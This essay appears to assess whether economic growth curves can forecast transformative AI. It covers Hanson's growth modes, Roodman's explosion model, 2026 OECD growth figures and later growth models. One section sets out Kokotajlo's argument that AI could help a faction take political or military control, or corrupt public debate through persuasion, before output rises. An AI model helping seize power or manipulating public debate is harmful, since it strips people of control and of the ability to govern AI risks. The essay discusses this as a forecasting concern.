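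Hanson suggests that a new growth mode may be impossible until the economy reaches some minimum size, so he uses economic output to estimate when the next one will begin. Output grew about 480-fold during the hunting mode and about 190-fold during the farming mode. Growth in the industrial mode had already exceeded both figures by 2000, so on this basis the next mode was due in 1976 or 1996. If the industrial mode lasts 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the date is 2072. A different way of counting doublings gives 2067, 2075 and 2120.

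Hanson tested the method by using only data up to 1900. The estimated doubling time of the industrial mode was 6.4 years, almost unchanged. But the estimated date when industry became dominant moved from 2020 to 2060, and the model forecast 22-fold growth in the 20th century, when output grew 37-fold. He concludes that the method is better at estimating growth rates than dates.

Even the growth rate Hanson expected now looks doubtful. He thought the economy would gradually approach a doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of 11.6% a year, and he put the doubling time around 2000 at roughly 15 years. On standard figures, output has doubled only about every 24 years since 1980. His forecast of the next growth mode also rests on just three earlier speed-ups, one of them in brain size.

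### Roodman's accelerating curve

David Roodman sees much the same history as one long acceleration. The data in his *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) begin in 10,000 BC with four million people living on $400 a year each, which gives a gross world product (GWP) of $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, and end in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. He chose GWP over population because he thinks output better indicates a society's capacity to innovate. He left out earlier dates because the figures become mostly conjecture, and because ideas probably spread very differently before people had language.

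Growth can accelerate because a larger economy has more to invest in new technology. In Roodman's example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investing that output doubles every input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the level of technology doubles it again, so output rises fourfold. The next generation has four times as much to invest, which triples every input, so output rises ninefold.

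Textbook growth models avoid this by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate whatever the economy does. Roodman argues that this assumption builds in steady growth, and that accelerating growth is easier to explain than steady growth. That is a fair point about the long run, when richer societies plainly invented more.

His equation, set out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), adds random shocks:

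dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY) dt + σY^(1+B/2) dW

Y is GWP and dY is its change over a very short time dt. The term with *s* is growth from reinvested output, and δ is a steady gain or loss, such as knowledge that people forget. The last term adds a random shock dW, whose size depends on σ. Dividing by Y gives a growth rate of

sY^B + δ, plus shocks.

The economy grows at a constant average rate if B is zero, and growth speeds up as the economy gets larger if B is above zero. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of GWP raises the first term by 46%.

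The shocks stand for events such as plagues and lucky inventions. They have lasting effects, because an economy that loses output also has less to reinvest. In one set of 20 simulated histories starting in 10,000 BC, output becomes infinite before 3000 BC in one history and is still finite in AD 5000 in others. Starting from actual output in 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. In the fitted model, the chance that this explosion never happens is about 1 in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make it possible instead of inevitable.

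Output can't become infinite, so Roodman takes the model's projection of infinite output only as a sign of direction. Growth might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, before something outside the model stopped it, such as the time people need to adopt inventions or the supply of energy. In one simulation he added natural resources that production uses up, and output took off as before but then collapsed.

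### The curve in 2026

It is possible to check the forecast against growth today. Without the shocks and δ, Roodman's equation gives

Y = constant / (2047 − year)^(1/B),

and the growth rate is (1/B) / (2047 − year). He extends the line through his data to $500 trillion ten years before 2047 and $30.7 quadrillion one year before. Output therefore rises 61.4-fold as the remaining time shrinks tenfold, which makes the exponent log₁₀(61.4), or 1.79. This is close to 1/0.55, as it should be. Growth in 2026 should be about

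1.79 / (2047 − 2026) = 8.5%.

The latest official figure for global growth is 3.2%, from forecasts published on 4 December by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries. The Business Times' *OECD lifts global growth forecasts as economy weathers energy shock* (2026) reports that the OECD expects 3.3% in both 2027 and 2028, compared with the 9.4% that the line requires by 2028.

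The line passed 3.2% in 1991, and the economy has fallen further behind it since. The line puts GWP in 2026 at $133 trillion in 1990 dollars. If output has grown 3% a year since 2019, actual GWP is about $91 trillion, roughly a third less.

The shortfall has lasted for decades, which is stronger evidence against the model than one slow year would be, since the model allows for shocks. Roodman fitted the model to the data before each date and checked where the next figure fell among the simulated outcomes. If the model were right, the figures would be scattered evenly across the simulated range. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, so growth in the 19th century was much faster than earlier history implied, while all four figures since 1990 were low.

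Steady growth also makes the forecast date later. A curve with an exponent of 1.79 reaches infinity 1.79/0.032, or 56, years after the point where growth is 3.2% a year. Matched to current growth, the curve would put the explosion in 2082. If growth were still 3.2% in 2036, the date would move to 2092. Roodman's forecast has already shifted in a similar way. Its median was 2031 when he stopped his data in 2000, and adding 19 years of data moved it 16 years later, to 2047.

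### What the range leaves out

The range of 16 years either way is twice the standard error of the median date, so it describes how precisely the data determine that median if the equation is correct. It doesn't include the spread of possible histories around the median or, more importantly, the chance that the equation is wrong. The table shows Roodman's results from other data.

| Change from the preferred version | Median explosion year |
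|---|---|
| None | 2047 |
| Older figures lowered, the oldest by 63% | 2050 |
| Older figures raised, the oldest 2.7-fold | 2043 |
| Data start in 1 million BC | 2041 |
| Data start in 1 million BC, with yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| Data stop in 2000 | 2031 |
| Data stop in 2000, De Long's figures | 2022 |
| Population instead of GWP | 2175 |

With the same equation and method, replacing output with population delays the predicted date by 128 years, eight times the stated margin of error. The model fits output per person so badly that the median simulated history explodes before 6600 BC.

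The ancient data are easy to criticize because the earliest GWP figures are just estimated population multiplied by an assumed subsistence income. Roodman uses error margins of 100% for 10,000 BC, 75% for AD 1 and 25% for 1700. Estimates of ancient population usually agree to within 30%, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate, because scholars have copied and adjusted one another's figures.

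The income estimates are no more reliable. Roodman filled gaps before 1500 by assuming that income per person rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows income per person falling from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, although historians think average incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death. De Long's method had world income per person rising by about a fifth between AD 1 and 1000, but the economic historian Angus Maddison later published estimates for those dates that showed a slight fall.

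Errors in the estimated level of ancient output hardly affect the projected date, as the second and third rows of the table show. They matter more for the claim that growth accelerated throughout history. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* projects the explosion from separate periods. Growth from about AD 1 to 500 puts it between 1700 and 2000, growth from 500 to 1000 puts it around 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 puts it in the late 20th century.

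Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* finds it beyond dispute that growth has been dramatically faster since the industrial revolution than before, but points out that this could reflect either continuous acceleration or a new growth mode. If Hanson is right that growth comes in modes, steady growth since 1950 is what we should expect, and the economy hasn't fallen behind a predicted acceleration. A faster mode could still begin, but Roodman's curve wouldn't help predict when.

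### From infinite output to transformative AI

Kokotajlo calculates that an explosion in 2047 means transformative AI (TAI) in about 2037, when growth on Roodman's curve becomes fast enough to meet Cotra's definition. Growth in 2037 is 1.79/10, or 18%, which compounds to about 20% over a year, the bottom of the range in that definition. Growth reaches the top of the range, 30%, in 2040.

The choice of threshold therefore matters much less than the date when the curve reaches infinity. If the curve has to match current growth, it reaches infinity in 2082, and the same calculation gives TAI in 2072.

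Kokotajlo's wider objection would apply even if the curve fitted perfectly. He wants to know when people will lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, which he calls the point of no return. In Kokotajlo's view, this could well come before world growth rises, for several reasons:

- New AI abilities usually appear first in very expensive systems. A single AI that costs $1 million a day might be enough to control a political faction, whereas automating ordinary jobs requires AI that is cheaper than people.
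- Speeding up the whole economy requires new products and factories, which can take years longer than a political or military takeover.
- Rival powers might keep their best AI for themselves, so that it never reaches the market.
- AI used for persuasion might damage public debate so badly that people could no longer agree on how to manage the risks.

Kokotajlo also offers a historical precedent for control of the world shifting without a jump in output. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and other societies could do little to reverse it. World output was still on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and growth did not pick up much until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on the comparison. Europeans took centuries to gain that control, and AI might raise growth in much less time.

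### Replies, and the case for national GDP

One reply in favor of gross world product (GWP) is that it is at least concrete and easy to measure, but Kokotajlo would rather have an imprecise measure of the right thing. Another reply is that AI can be useful in far more ways than it can be catastrophic, so growth should rise before a catastrophe. He answers that world growth will rise only after AI has taken over an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%, and that AI able to do so much could probably also cause a point of no return.

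His answer succeeds against GWP but works less well against narrower economic measures, because AI companies can earn a great deal long before AI does 30% of the world's work. Kokotajlo accepts that the market value of the leading AI projects would be a significantly better measure than GWP. But market value is also flawed, because investors change their minds much faster than AI changes. The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that South Korea's main share index fell 5.5% in one day in October during a sell-off of AI-related shares across Asia.

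A forecaster could also track GDP only in the countries that lead in AI, because world growth averages them with countries where AI has barely begun to spread. Suppose a country that produces a quarter of world output raised its growth from 2.5% to 10%. World growth would rise only from 3.2% to 5.1%. The use of AI is concentrated enough for this to matter, since the United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment.

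National figures have their own distortion, because GDP excludes imports. When an American company fills a data centre with foreign chips, the purchase adds to investment, but statisticians subtract the same amount as imports. Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund expects this to offset the boost from AI in the United States, while countries that supply the hardware, such as South Korea and Malaysia, grow faster. The OECD forecasts American growth of 2.5% in 2026 and 2.4% in 2027. National GDP would probably show the effects of advanced AI sooner than GWP, but it would not reflect an AI that gained power without raising any country's output.

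### Growth theory and the order of events

Roodman's curve is less convincing as a forecast of AI because economic theory mostly describes what happens after AI arrives, rather than linking present growth to the arrival date. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a 2021 report by Davidson, explains that ordinary growth models usually predict explosive growth once machines can replace workers. More output then pays for more machines, which produce more output. For most of history the same feedback ran through population growth, as in Kremer's model.

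Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, define explosive growth as a year in which GWP exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%. In their simplest model, AI does all the work, so output depends on technology *A* and capital *K*, which includes the computers that run the AI:

Y = A K^β

Growth accelerates if β + *r* is above 1, where *r* is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1%. An estimate based on data from the American economy gives an *r* of about 0.32, so β has to be above 0.68 for growth to accelerate. If doubling all the machines doubles output, β is 1, which is well above that threshold.

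The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that such results are too sensitive to β. If β is slightly below 1, returns to capital diminish and growth eventually slows to an ordinary rate, while if it is slightly above 1, output accelerates towards infinity. This is true if technology is fixed, but including research lowers the threshold to 0.68, which leaves a reasonable margin. A shortage of land or energy could still use up that margin, and nobody has measured *r* in an economy growing at near 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

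When choosing an input metric, the order of events matters more than how likely they are. In these models, growth jumps because AI can already replace workers. A forecaster cannot infer from growth of 3.2% how far away that AI is, because the models allow growth to stay steady until it arrives.

### Advanced AI with ordinary growth

Growth could also stay modest for years after AI becomes very capable, because the tasks it can't do hold back the rest of the economy. Economists call this a Baumol effect. Suppose that every task is essential and takes the same amount of labour. If AI takes over a fraction *f* of the tasks at almost no cost, and the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). The annual growth this adds depends on how long adoption takes.

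| Share of tasks AI takes over | Output multiplies by | Added growth over 10 years | Added growth over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 7% a year | 2% a year |
| 90% | 10 | 26% a year | 8% a year |
| 99% | 100 | 58% a year | 17% a year |

AI that can do 90% of all tasks would produce the growth that Cotra's definition of TAI requires if companies adopt it within a decade, but far less if they take 30 years. Her definition avoids this dependence on adoption speed by assuming full adoption, but GDP statistics reflect only the adoption that has happened so far.

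AI adoption was still shallow in late 2026. An OECD survey found that fewer than 10% of people use AI for work daily, and that most companies using AI have not reorganised their work around it (The Straits Times, *OECD hikes global growth outlook despite energy shock*, 2026). In its forecasts, the OECD assumes that AI will raise productivity by only 0.2% to 0.6%.

An effect that small is hard to separate from everything else that moves GDP. An International Monetary Fund official said that world growth in 2026 would have been 2.5% instead of 3.1% if countries and companies had not drawn down oil reserves and taken other steps against the energy shock. That difference of 0.6 percentage points equals the top of the OECD's range for AI. Much of AI's current contribution to GDP also comes from spending on data centres and chips, which counts as output when companies build them, whether or not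 the AI they run turns out to be useful.

GDP also misses some of the value of new products. Suppose AI cuts the price of legal advice a hundredfold and people use ten times as much of it, so spending on it falls by 90%. If statisticians treat AI advice as the same service at a lower price, they record a tenfold rise in real output. If they treat it as a different product, they may record little more than the fall in spending.

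De Long thought that official figures missed so much of the improvement in products that he multiplied total growth between 1800 and 2000 by an extra factor of four, which adds about 0.7 percentage points a year. That partly explains why Hanson, who used De Long's data, found faster economic growth than standard figures show. Roodman left the adjustment out because products also improved before 1800, by amounts nobody can measure. His choice is reasonable, but it makes the historical curve depend partly on a judgement about which improvements to count.

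### When output pays for compute

In Cotra's model, output sets a ceiling on spending on compute. Other models let AI raise the ceiling by making the economy larger.

Erdil and Besiroglu offer a simple calculation of this feedback. They estimate that hardware performing as much computation as a human brain costs about $15,000. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, that would be the price of a digital worker. In their model, output grows more than 30% a year if

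cost per digital worker ≤ $150,000 × *s*^(10/7),

where *s* is the share of output that the economy invests. At $15,000, the economy has to invest about 20% of its output, which many Western countries have done. At $50,000 the share rises to 46%, and at $150,000 the economy would have to invest everything it produced. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that AI software will match the brain's efficiency.

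Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, 2025) is a fuller model with three parts that run in a loop. Investment in chips, data centres and research produces effective compute. Effective compute determines which tasks AI can do and how many digital workers the economy can run. AI, people and other capital then produce output, part of which pays for the next round of investment. The costs of expanding production quickly slow the loop. Users can set limits on how efficient hardware can become and choose whether workers who lose their tasks all move to other work or leave the workforce for good.

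In a model like this, compute growth is partly a result of the forecast, whereas Cotra had to project spending in advance. The two approaches may differ only modestly until AI has transformed the economy. If AI receives a fixed share of output and chips keep improving at their present rate, raising economic growth from 3% to 20% a year shortens the wait for a thousandfold increase in compute only from 16 years to 12. Raising AI's share of output tenfold while growth stays at 3% shortens the 16-year wait by about five years. Investors' willingness to spend a larger share of existing output on AI can therefore matter as much as extremely fast growth.

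GATE simplifies a great deal to connect all this. In its basic version, a single planner who foresees the future chooses how much to invest for everyone's benefit. Real companies don't know whether the next data centre will pay for itself, so they may invest less than the planner would. An optional part of the model allows for this uncertainty. The model leaves out data shortages, new kinds of work that might appear, and productivity growth unrelated to AI.

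Users must also supply the amount of effective compute that full automation requires. GATE can calculate how soon a growing economy would pay for that amount. But if the users' estimate is 1,000 times too low, the forecast date will be many years too early, however well the model represents the economy.
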